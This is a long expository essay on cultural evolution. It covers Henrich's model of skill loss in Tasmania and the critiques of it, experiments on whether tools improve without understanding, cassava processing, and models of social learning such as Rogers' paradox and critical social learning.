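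The Tasmanians may never have had some of these things, so the gap alone doesn't prove that they lost any. The clearest evidence of loss is a decline in bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. After that, bone tools disappeared from the record. Wear marks suggest that people had used some of them to make warm clothing.

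Fish bones also disappeared, about 3,800 years ago. Later Tasmanians refused the fish Europeans offered them and seemed disgusted at the idea of eating it. One archaeologist has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians had never fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the later layers, where the fish bones stop, but his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

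### How a group can forget a skill

Henrich wanted to explain how people as intelligent as anyone else could lose a skill they still needed. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Of the girls who learn from the best net-maker, for example, most will make worse nets than hers, but a few will make better ones through luck, error or experiment.

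In the model, learners who copy typically fall short by α, and β measures how widely their results spread around this. A few learners do very well, which brings the average shortfall slightly below α, to α − βγ, where γ is a constant of about 0.577 (unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning).

In a group of N people, the best person's skill exceeds the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learners gain that much by copying her instead of someone average, and then lose α − βγ in the copying. The average skill z̄ therefore changes in each generation by:

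Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − βγ) = −α + β(γ + ln N)

A group keeps its skill only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest number of learners that can maintain it:

N* = exp(α/β − γ)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 616 learners, and one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,674. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He leaves out children and older people, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and arrives at 800 to 1,000 learners of each sex. That would be enough for the easier skill but not the harder one.

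| Number of learners | Change per generation, α/β = 7 | Change per generation, α/β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87β | +0.87β |
| 1,000 | +0.48β | −0.52β |
| 500 | −0.21β | −1.21β |

When a population shrinks, it can keep improving its simpler tools while its more complex ones get worse. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became smaller and finer as bone tools disappeared. The decline stops when people settle for a tool that is easier to copy, such as a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one.

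Mistakes are also useful in the model, provided people make different ones. If everybody makes the same mistake, β is small, no learner surpasses her teacher by much, and the group needs to be far larger to avoid losing skill. Adding learners helps less than one might expect because the change in each generation depends on the logarithm of their number, so doubling it adds just 0.69β.

In Henrich's model, a skill fades over generations even though every learner has an expert to copy. In Greenland, an epidemic seems to have killed the experts, which can happen within a year. The Polar Inuit are therefore evidence that a lost skill can stay lost, but not that skills erode slowly as Henrich describes.

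### Whether the Tasmanians lost skills or stopped needing them

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices. One has suggested that grease protected them from the weather better than clothing did, and another that they had no reason to fish when they could eat seals and seabirds. Henrich answers by comparing them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar climate ten degrees farther south. They also hunted seals and greased their skin, but they sewed capes and moccasins, fished with nets and barbed spears, and built bark canoes with proper paddles. Making a bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps and seven tools. Their example suggests that such equipment is useful even on a cold, wet coast.

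There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. By Henrich's formula, the contact must matter much more than the doubling, because going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 raises the hardest ratio a group can sustain only from about 7.5 to 8.2.

The comparison makes it less likely that Tasmanians gave up so much by choice, but it doesn't show that copying errors were to blame. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that if the population had been too small to maintain difficult skills, those skills should have disappeared first. They say the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After giving these up, Tasmanians kept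 more difficult skills, such as weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre, and learning a large body of songs and dances.

This is a strong objection to using Tasmania as proof of the model, but its strength depends on what the bone points were for. Sharpening a bone is easy, while sewing a fitted garment with it is much harder. If the tools disappeared because people had forgotten how to sew, the harder skill did go first. The wear marks are some evidence for this, but they aren't conclusive. The two sides also disagree about boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the Tasmanians' difficult skills, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull.

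In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the rest of the critique but left Tasmania for a separate paper, because the evidence needed a detailed review. They added that little in the theory depends on this case. Vaesen's team responded with *Reply to Henrich et al*, subtitled "the Tasmanian effect and other red herrings".

### Whom people really copy

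Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the model's assumptions. They say that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that nobody has shown that any ancient population copied only its best member. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or copied whatever most people did, population size had no consistent effect on skill.

Henrich had considered parents in 2004. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes:

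Δz̄ = p[−α + β(γ + ln N)]

Skill then rises or falls more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain it stays the same. Population size stops mattering only when p is exactly zero. Henrich and colleagues think p is well above zero for real people, because they tend to learn the basics at home and later look for someone better. Aka boys, for example, learn to hunt from great elephant hunters as well as from their fathers. The exact shape of the distribution matters less. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports that Henrich's main result still holds if skill follows a bell curve, although the risk of loss is then somewhat lower.

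Another objection is that people can respond to a decline by practising more, trading for what they need or accepting a poorer result. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets until disease kills some of its members and the rest catch only 90. The survivors might well keep their nets, since they have fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools don't get worse so gradually. A hunter who has forgotten how to make a bowstring has no working bow, and therefore no reason to remember how to feather an arrow.

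Each reply seems right for some tools. A net with a few bad knots still catches fish, so its makers have time to notice the problem and improve, but someone who could repair a leaking kayak may drown before getting the chance.

### Counting tools and counting people

If the theory is right, larger populations should generally have more tools, or more complicated ones. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Two supported the theory and six did not.

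In one of the supportive studies, from 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more complex toolkits. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covers 40 groups from several continents. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tool a group had, and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of food shortage explained no further variation. Mark Collard, who led this study, also worked on most of the unsupportive studies and on Vaesen's critique.

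The studies that don't support this idea mostly looked at foragers. In four of the six, only measures of environmental risk correlated with more complex tools, perhaps because people who may starve if a hunt fails put more effort into making better equipment.

Henrich and colleagues object to how these researchers counted people. The theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge, which can include people from several census groups. One dataset treats nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, though Shoshone groups intermarried and met for rituals every year. Many groups in the region traded with one another, and some used the same shell money. Testing the theory by treating such groups as separate populations is like expecting small American cities to have fewer tools than large ones.

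Some of the population counts also look unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared the source behind most of the unsupportive results with an older review of census figures. The populations matched for only one of 15 groups, and for another group the figures were 360 and 3,900. They add that three of the six studies used the same or very similar data, and that another of the six contained no test.

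A poor measure of population can easily hide a real effect, so the forager data are weaker evidence against the theory than a score of six to two suggests, though they aren't evidence for it. Researchers will also need to measure contact between groups before they test the theory, or they could explain away any failed prediction by saying that the true population was larger.

Neither of the supportive studies accounted for specialisation. Large farming societies can support specialists, and a blacksmith who works iron all day may become skilled through practice, not because he had thousands of people to copy. Henrich and colleagues think specialisation itself depends on a group's size and its contact with others. That may be true, but the model's copying errors would still be only part of the explanation.

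*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes the evidence as mixed and notes that population size may predict toolkits better among food producers than among foragers. Contact between groups could help explain the difference. In simulations of Central African foragers, *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* finds that thinly spread camps can keep useful knowledge if they adopt it from distant camps at least as fast as they lose it. In another model, from *Greater than the sum of its parts*, splitting a population sharply reduces the number of tools each group has. When inventions come from combining existing tools, the number of tools rises with the fourth power of population size, so a group of 200 would end up with 16 times as many tools as a group of 100. That is far steeper than the logarithmic relationship in Henrich's model, but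 the two models measure different things, and this one assumes that small groups lose tools more often.

### Groups in the laboratory

In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and his colleagues showed groups of people how to make two virtual tools, a simple one that earned a small reward and a complex one that earned a large one. According to Henrich and colleagues' summary, small groups were much more likely than large ones to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the complex one. The players could see how well everyone in their group had done and choose whom to copy, so they did not need to follow Henrich's extreme rule for his prediction to hold.

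Having more people to copy can also hinder improvement. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which successive participants tried to make paper planes that flew farther. Those who could learn from one earlier participant improved over the generations, but those who could learn from two or four did not, although they had access to better planes. Having several planes to study may have overloaded their memories and made it harder to tell what was worth copying. Those who learned from one participant improved no more than people who worked alone.

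In everyday life, people can ignore most of their neighbours and learn from the most skilled. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, who ran the plane-making experiment, accept in *Reply to Martens* (2019) that large populations may help under other conditions. Their result suggests that a large population helps only learners who can tell whom to watch.

Groups can also have too much contact. In 2016 Derex and Boyd compared groups of the same size. In some, every member could see everyone else's solutions, while others were split into partly connected subgroups. People in the fully connected groups soon copied whoever was ahead, and their solutions became alike. The partly connected groups kept a wider variety of solutions and used it to build complex ones that the fully connected groups never reached. This fits Henrich's worry that AIs in constant contact might be too uniform. Tasmania had the opposite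 problem, since nothing came across the strait.

### Getting a lost skill back

Researchers who reject Henrich's account of why skills disappear still have to explain why people don't reinvent them. Henrich suggests that people may reinvent them many times without lasting effect. A gifted Tasmanian might have made a barbed spear, but if her pupils made worse ones and their pupils made worse ones still, the design would have died out within a few generations. His claim is hard to check because such a short-lived design would leave nothing for archaeologists to find, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had reinvented it.

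The few recoveries on record mostly depended on outside help. The Polar Inuit had migrants to copy. Weavers in Tonga lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, and people later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum piece, which at least showed them the result they had to reproduce. The Banks Islanders of the South Pacific went without canoes for a time and had gradually begun to build them again by the mid-nineteenth century, but the new canoes were cruder than the old ones and couldn't travel beyond the local islands. In the nearby Torres Islands, people were still using flimsy bamboo catamarans in the early twentieth century, although they had the materials for better boats.

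*The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, explains why having a good idea of the finished object isn't enough to make it. A kayak has many parts in different materials, and changing one part can spoil the others. Even small improvements can take a long time. Blacksmiths in North America needed about a century to give the European trade axe a heavier, flatter back, which made it swing more accurately and let it drive a wedge.

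This supports Patel's claim that individuals can't rebuild what they inherit, at least for tools like these and within a lifetime or two. But the Banks Islanders recovered part of what they had lost, so the evidence doesn't support a fixed limit.

Machines may escape the loss that Henrich describes because, as Sutton noted, copies of a digital system can keep what the original has learned. In Henrich's terms, exact copying makes both α and β zero. A million copies of a program would then be no more likely than one to lose a skill. But copying alone would never improve the skill, because a copy would differ from the original only if it also learned something for itself.

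## Whether people must understand a technology to improve it

Every improvement to a tool starts with someone who does things differently from her teacher. The first person to crack nuts on a rock with a hollow in it may have reasoned that the hollow would stop them rolling away. Or she may have picked up the rock without thinking and opened more nuts than usual, so her relatives began looking for similar rocks. People would end up using the same kind of rock either way, so we can't determine from the tool alone whether they found it by reasoning or by chance.

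### Lucky changes or good ideas

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich favour an explanation of how complicated tools improve that relies on luck. People copy whoever gets the best results, so changes that happen to help will spread, and most others die out. After enough generations, a bow like the Inuit's can be excellent even if none of its makers knew why it worked.

Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives individuals' reasoning a larger role. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, armour and speed, which take many generations to evolve. He argues that people can get round these defences within one lifetime because they reason about causes, using intuitive ideas of how objects, living things and other minds work. They then adjust their inventions according to how well they work.

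His best example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters light a piece of old termite nest at the mouth of a burrow, because it burns slowly and gives off a lot of smoke. They find the other entrances by watching for smoke, seal them, and dig where they hear the animal moving. Once, they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a long vine and twirled it down the burrow, while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the surface to show how far to dig. They found the armadillo at the next attempt.

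The vine trick seems unlikely to have been a copying error. But Pinker acknowledges that the hunters had learned some of what they knew from earlier generations, and a man who had never hunted armadillos probably wouldn't have thought of it.

The psychologists Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room* (2020), object that research on culture has concentrated on social abilities such as imitation and teaching, and has neglected *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how physical objects act on one another. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) describes this ability as a filter that keeps relevant information and rejects the rest, whether the information comes from other people or from experience. A girl who reasons this way while watching her aunt crack a nut works out what the blow does to the nut's seam,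 and can then reconstruct a good blow even if she missed part of the demonstration.

*Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* argues that people need causal understanding even to reproduce someone else's use of a tool. That is too strong as a general rule, since children copy steps even when they can see that the steps do nothing. A 2025 brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools*, supports the weaker claim that people think about the physics while they watch others make tools. It can't show that tools would stop improving without this reasoning.

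### A wheel that rolls faster each generation

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether a device could improve while its makers' understanding stayed the same. They built a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which made 20,736 arrangements. French university students each had five tries at making the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible.

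The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements. After five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether the two would be equally fast.

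Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. Weights far from the axle make it harder to set spinning, as measured by the moment of inertia:

I = Σ m r²

Here m is the mass of each weight and r is its distance from the centre. A weight in the outermost position, about 37 cm out, adds about 33 times as much to I as one in the innermost position, 6.5 cm out. But a wheel also starts faster if its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side. Moving the centre of mass there requires placing some weight farther out, which raises I, so the best wheel balances the two effects.

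The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour at the end of the first student's turn to 145.7 at the end of the fifth's. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The average score on the ten questions was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the last. Students who guessed would have scored 3.3 on average.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, while 32 received one that covered a single principle and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built balanced wheels. They understood inertia better than students without a theory, but understood the centre of mass less well.

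The theory seems to have done this by limiting what the students tried, much as a lesson about a squeak limited what the children tried in Bonawitz's experiment. Students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels developed the same one-sided understanding.

Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, argues in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding. "Learners do not tinker at random," he said, pointing out that the students had avoided changes that made the wheel worse in every way. Derex's team doesn't deny that intelligence helped. The scores were also above chance from the start, which supports Morin. The experiment therefore shows that a tool can improve without *better* understanding, but not how much the students' initial understanding contributed.

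### The same wheel in Lyon

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak and his colleagues suggest that the test might have hidden what students learned, because "no difference" was never the right answer. A student who expected each of the three answers to be right equally often would choose "no difference" about three times in ten and get those questions wrong, however well she understood wheels.

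They rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. They also wrote two new tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers and no "no difference" option, and also gave the tests to a control group that never used the wheel. In this version, which they published in 2021, understanding rose along with speed.

The objection to the original test is fair. Wrong answers that had nothing to do with physics could have hidden a modest rise in scores, though they would not have made the scores flat by themselves. But Osiurak's team changed both the wheel and the test, so we can't be sure which change produced the different result.

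A rise in understanding also does not show that understanding made the wheels faster, because the understanding could have been a by-product of the improvement. Later students inherited faster wheels, and watching two fast wheels roll gives a student better evidence about what makes a wheel fast.

### Taking the causes away

A more direct test is to make reasoning useless and see whether improvement stops. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex ran this test online with 900 people, again in chains of five.

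Some players adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four sliders and were paid the same amount as for a wheel with the matching settings, but nobody told them about a wheel. They could still discover patterns, such as that moving a certain slider outwards usually raised their pay. For the remaining players, the researchers randomly shuffled the payments among the arrangements, so finding one good arrangement didn't help them find another.

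In the first experiment, players in all three versions tended to start with balanced arrangements, perhaps because they liked symmetry. A balanced wheel always rolls, so this habit gave players a head start unless the payments had been shuffled. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which one weight was twice as heavy as the others and the slowest wheel that still rolled paid best.

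| Version | Average gain per generation, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheel | 1.23p | 0.74p |
| Sliders with the wheel's payments | 1.61p | 1.01p |
| Sliders with shuffled payments | 1.29p | 0.97p |

Payments rose even when reasoning could not help. Slider players who had a pattern to find earned more than those who didn't, by an estimated 11 pence a try in the first experiment and 4 pence in the second, out of a maximum of 40. In the second experiment, most of this advantage came in the first three generations. After that, searching in promising places also brought players close to arrangements that didn't roll and paid nothing.

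Saral and colleagues conclude that rough causal ideas help most when a tool is still poor. Once it is good, most changes make it worse, and people's ideas are too imprecise to identify the few that don't. Seeing the wheel influenced which arrangements people tried first but did not raise their earnings. This counts against the claim that improvement depends on a special ability to reason about physical things, at least for adjusting an existing device. Saral and colleagues accept that inventing a new tool, or combining two old ones, may require more.

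Their shuffled version also shows how little selection needs. Someone who tries arrangements at random and keeps the best can expect, after n tries, to have found one better than this fraction of all arrangements:

n / (n + 1)

After five tries that is 83 per cent, and after 25 it is 96 per cent. The formula gives the same result whether five people have five tries each or one person has 25. Neither Derex's 2019 experiment nor this one included a person working alone for 25 tries, so they show that selection can work without insight, but not that it requires a population. A population becomes necessary when the tries would take longer than one lifetime, or when a failed try can kill the person making it.

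### What Hadza bowmakers know

Students who have never seen the wheel before may understand it less well than craftspeople understand their own tools. In a study published in 2021, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore interviewed skilled bowmakers among the Hadza, who depend on their bows for food, and compared their beliefs with what engineers and experimenters have found about trade-offs in bow design. For example, changing the string to make an arrow fly faster can also make the bow vibrate more.

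Saral and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence that the bowmakers had a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient. *Cultural evolution*, a commentary in the journal that published the study, concludes only that sophisticated technology can evolve "without complete causal understanding". Pinker could accept that conclusion, since he doesn't claim that anyone's understanding is complete.

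According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), the team planned to investigate which features of the bow are associated with causal knowledge, and whether bowmakers learn them through experience, teaching or watching. Those answers would be more informative about the dispute than an overall verdict on what bowmakers know.

Interviews are also a limited test of understanding. A bowmaker may feel that a bow is too stiff without being able to explain the physics. And what bowmakers know today doesn't show what the inventors knew, because people can keep using a design after forgetting the reasons for it. Faithful copying may even contribute to this forgetting, because someone who has only made bows of one length has never seen what a different length would do. Similarly, students who built only balanced wheels learned little about unbalanced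 ones.

People can sometimes work out the reasons for an object's design by examining it. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which reports an experiment on basket-making, argues that reasoning about causes let beginners plan and build their first basket. It adds that someone who finds a discarded tool may be able to work out how to make another, but that this becomes less plausible as it gets harder to tell how the tool was constructed.

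### A poison that acts slowly

It can be harder to tell whether a food is safe than whether a bow shoots well. Cassava is a starchy root that feeds people across the tropics, and its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Cooks make them safe by combining steps such as grating, soaking, fermenting and drying. A large dose of cyanide causes illness quickly, but smaller doses can cause harm over months or years. The root may also lose much of its bitterness before it is safe, so a cook who relies on taste may stop processing it too soon.

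Suppose a cook shortens the soaking, which doubles each person's yearly chance of an illness from 2 to 4 per cent (invented figures). Her family of six would average 1.2 cases in ten years with the full soak and 2.4 with the shorter one, and she could easily attribute the difference to bad luck. Over the same period, two villages of 500 people each would average 100 cases with the full soak and 200 with the shorter one. That difference is large enough for selection to favour the full soak if the healthier village grows faster or attracts imitators, even if nobody connects the illness with the soaking.

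Henrich uses cassava to argue that people can pass on an effective method without knowing what its steps do, but Pinker lists the detoxification of plants among the achievements of human reasoning. His view is plausible for the early stages, because a bitter taste or a sudden stomach ache gives a cook something to reason about. Reasoning is a much less likely source for any step whose only benefit appears years later.

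Selection also works poorly when harm is delayed. Copying the best cook works only if people can tell who she is, and a careful cook and a careless one both serve meals that seem fine at the time. That leaves slower and cruder forms of selection, such as the decline of families that often fall ill. Without a record of how people developed the method, nobody can say how much each process contributed.

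### Passing on the reasons

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* challenges Henrich's use of cassava, arguing that people who have lost the usual materials, or have to adapt an old tool to a new task, often need to know why the method worked. If the stream dries up, for example, a cook who has learned only to soak cassava for three days can't look for another way to remove the poison, because she doesn't know that soaking removes it.

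*Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (2025) tested whether what groups pass on depends on how often conditions change. Over six generations, players in a fishing game left messages for the next generation, without being told whether conditions would change. When conditions stayed the same, they mostly recommended a bait. When the right bait changed between generations, they were more likely to describe which fish were worth catching and leave their successors to find out how to catch them.

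The adaptation was incomplete, since players in the changing world still often recommended a bait, probably because it had worked throughout their own turn. Only groups in the stable world improved over the six generations. Explanations are therefore most valuable when conditions change, but people don't reliably provide them then.

Poor explanations can also help bad practices survive. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions and hinders cumulative cultural evolution*, varied a task's appearance to make certain solutions seem more or less appealing. They found that wasteful solutions that did nothing could develop and persist because people found them intuitively appealing, and they suggest that practices such as bloodletting lasted for the same reason. Intuitions about causes affect which ideas people try and keep, so selection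 can favour plausible ideas even when they don't work.

### Who does the learning

If people improve tools mainly by reasoning, culture gives capable individuals good material to learn from. If tools improve mainly through selection, the population is the learner, and it can preserve a method that none of its members could explain or would have invented. A child born into that population needs to copy the method before she understands it, if she ever does.

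Selection is a form of trial and error, so Sutton could cite it as evidence for his position. But the learner he describes benefits from its own trials, whereas in a population one person may suffer from a failed trial and another, born a century later, may benefit from a successful one. Patel argues that the later person gets that benefit by copying.

A machine could do much of this alone, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, but only with quick feedback on each trial, which eating cassava doesn't provide. Chemists solved that problem by identifying the poison as cyanide. They can now measure it in the flour, so a cook who shortens the soaking can learn the same day whether too much cyanide remains. Without the test, her village might have taken years to find out.

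## Why a population of copiers needs people who learn for themselves

A village that eats cassava needs only one cook to test the flour for cyanide, as long as the others copy how she prepares it. But testing takes time, so each cook would rather leave it to somebody else. If nobody tests, the village won't notice when a new variety needs a longer soak.

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) built a model in which this kind of free riding keeps culture from benefiting humans on average, even though natural selection gave them the capacity for it. Many people had assumed that if the capacity evolved this way, culture must be good for humans on average.

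### Cheap copying that leaves nobody better off

In a simplified version of his model, only one behaviour is right at any time, and it is worth b. Someone who works it out alone always succeeds, but the effort reduces her benefit by c, leaving b − c. Copiers avoid that loss and do whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did. In each generation, the environment changes with probability u, which makes all the old behaviour worthless.

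Let p be the share of people who copy, and q the average share who behave correctly. People who learn alone are always right. A copier is right only if the person she copied was right and nothing has changed since. So

q = (1 − p) + p(1 − u)q

which rearranges to

q = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

and a copier earns b(1 − u)q on average. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 0.1, people who learn alone always earn 0.6, and the rest depends on how many people copy:

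| Share who copy | Share behaving correctly | A copier's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 83% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The first copiers do very well, and the population's average earnings rise until about half the people copy. Copiers still earn more than solitary learners then, so copying keeps spreading. It stops when 83 per cent of people copy, because both groups then earn 0.6, the same as everybody earned before anyone copied. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox. The primatologist Franz (2009) notes that it contradicts a common explanation of human success, that culture helps us because copying takes less effort than learning alone.

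Each new copier uses knowledge without adding any, which leaves the other copiers worse off. Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial *Model 18* compares copiers to birds that follow others to food instead of looking for their own.

Making it easier to learn alone helps everyone in the long run. If c falls from 0.4 to 0.2, everyone ends up with 0.8 and only 56 per cent of people copy. Making copying easier has no lasting benefit, because more people copy until the advantage is gone. Copying can't spread unless u is smaller than c/b, so with the original numbers it would die out if the environment changed in more than four generations out of ten.

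In Rogers' own version, wrong behaviour does harm instead of earning nothing, but the same numbers again give 83 per cent copiers. He also calculated that for 90 per cent of people to copy and still behave appropriately, with a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and environment, changes in the environment would have to be 162 generations apart on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. Rogers suggested that tradition is a poor guide to which foods are worth looking for, because the best choices can change quickly. It should be a better guide to hunting techniques, which are hard to discover alone and go out of date slowly.

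### Copying first and then checking

Rogers accepted that human culture had let people settle habitats their ancestors couldn't, and concluded that his model must leave out whatever makes culture useful. The model's copiers choose whom to copy at random, never improve on what they copy, and don't consider how good their information is when deciding whether to copy.

Real learners do all of these things at least sometimes. Four-year-olds prefer speakers who have been right before, and the children in Glasgow and Beijing abandoned an adult's choice once it had failed. In 1995 Boyd and Richerson showed that culture can raise the average payoff if copying lets people learn for themselves with less effort or more accurately. For example, someone might copy when a problem is hard and experiment when it is easy.

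Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a simple rule that has this effect. A critical social learner works a problem out alone only if the behaviour she copied fails. Suppose that everyone does this and that checking is free. In most generations they copy correct behaviour and pay nothing. After a change they all find that the old behaviour has stopped working, and each pays c to replace it. Their average payoff is therefore

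b − uc = 1 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.96

People still learn from experience, but in only one generation out of ten. Someone who copied without checking would score 0.9, so plain copiers can't take over. Ordinary copiers do worse as they become more common, but *Model 18* also shows that critical learners do better, because more of the people they copy have checked their own behaviour.

The rule requires a result to check against, which is the ground truth that Sutton says a learner must have. If each check reduces a person's earnings by k, a population in which everyone checks earns 0.96 − k. Once k is above 0.06, a person can do better by skipping the check and copying people who check. When k is 0.1, 44 per cent of people end up skipping the check, and average earnings fall to 0.83. When k is 0.24 or more, checking is no longer worthwhile, and the population is back to earning 0.6.

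Mistakes in checking do less damage than one might expect. If people notice only half of the failures, the average is still 0.87, because the next generation can catch failures that the last one missed. The average is also 0.87 if people catch every failure but wrongly reject a quarter of the behaviour that works. But if they notice only one failure in ten, the average drops to 0.51, which is worse than if nobody had copied. Failure is easy to notice with the bitter nut, which tastes bad straight away, but cassava that causes illness years later is much closer to the one-in-ten case.

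Enquist and colleagues reached a similar conclusion under more general assumptions, including that people who learn alone sometimes fail. They found that other strategies cannot displace critical social learning unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

*Model 18* infers that members of a cultural species should mostly copy when young and experiment later. That doesn't follow from the model, which doesn't include age.

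### A tournament for learning strategies

In 2010 Luke Rendell and his colleagues, who included Boyd and Enquist, reported the results of a competition to find the best way of combining copying with learning alone. They offered a prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries, each a set of rules for a simulated creature. Its world contained 100 possible behaviours, whose rewards differed and changed over time.

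In each round a creature could do one of three things. It could *innovate*, which revealed the reward for a new behaviour. It could *observe*, which gave it a rough idea of what another creature was doing and how large a reward that earned. Or it could *exploit* a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn a reward itself.

The winner was *discountmachine*, by two graduate students, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. It learned almost entirely by observing others, and it gave less weight to older information.

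Copying worked so well because creatures usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Suppose one creature has tried three behaviours at random and uses the best of them. That behaviour is on average better than 75 per cent of all behaviours, by the same n/(n + 1) formula that applied to the wheels. A creature that innovates once finds a behaviour that is on average better than only 50 per cent. An observer benefits from three trials in one round, even though the demonstrator wasn't trying to teach. If the demonstrator picked at random from what it knew, the observer would do no better than by innovating.

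People filter their behaviour in this way too. The girl's aunt doesn't demonstrate the ways of cracking nuts that she gave up years ago. Rogers left this filtering out, because his solitary learners find the right answer at once and have no failures to discard.

But free riding was still a problem in the tournament. Rendell and his colleagues found that strategies that relied heavily on observing could displace strategies that mixed observing with individual learning, and leave the population with a lower average payoff. *Discountmachine* won by outcompeting other strategies, which doesn't mean it raised the average payoff.

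### How well people use what others know

The tournament's creatures followed the rules their designers gave them. Economists often use urns to study how real people weigh their own evidence against other people's choices. An urn contains mostly red or mostly green balls, and the players take turns drawing a ball in private and announcing a guess about which color is more common. Each player hears the earlier guesses but doesn't see the earlier draws.

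Suppose the first two players draw red and say so, and the third draws green. The evidence is still two to one in favour of red, so she should guess red. Everyone after her should also guess red, whatever they draw, so the others learn nothing new from their guesses. If each ball has a 60 per cent chance of matching the urn's main colour, the first two draws will both be misleading 16 per cent of the time, and every later player can then guess wrong despite reasoning sensibly.

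Real players rely on their own draws more than this. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Georg Weizsäcker, which found that people follow their own draw more often than is good for them. A later analysis of a larger dataset found a smaller bias, and a 2022 study found the bias only when a player's own draw conflicted with what others had guessed.

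Underusing other people's information costs a player money, but it can help those who come after her, because her guess reveals what she drew. But the draw is free in these games, so the experiments can't show whether people would pay to find something out for themselves, which Rogers' population needs some people to do.

People can also rely on others too much. In a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, players guessed in groups of four, after seeing the guesses of earlier groups. They would have done much better by ignoring the earlier guesses, apparently because they treated repetitions of the same evidence as independent evidence.

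Agranov and colleagues tested whether imitation could help even when other people's choices contained no new information. Students in groups of eight had 20 rounds to guess which colour of ball was more common in an urn with a six-to-four split. In one version, they saw every ball anyone in the group had drawn in earlier rounds. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. A perfect reasoner would count the balls and ignore the guesses.

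Students who also saw other students' guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often. They relied on these guesses mainly when the count was close, and in those cases they chose the leading colour 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for students who saw only the balls. When one colour was well ahead, they paid little attention to the guesses. The guesses seem to have helped because the other students had already done some of the counting.

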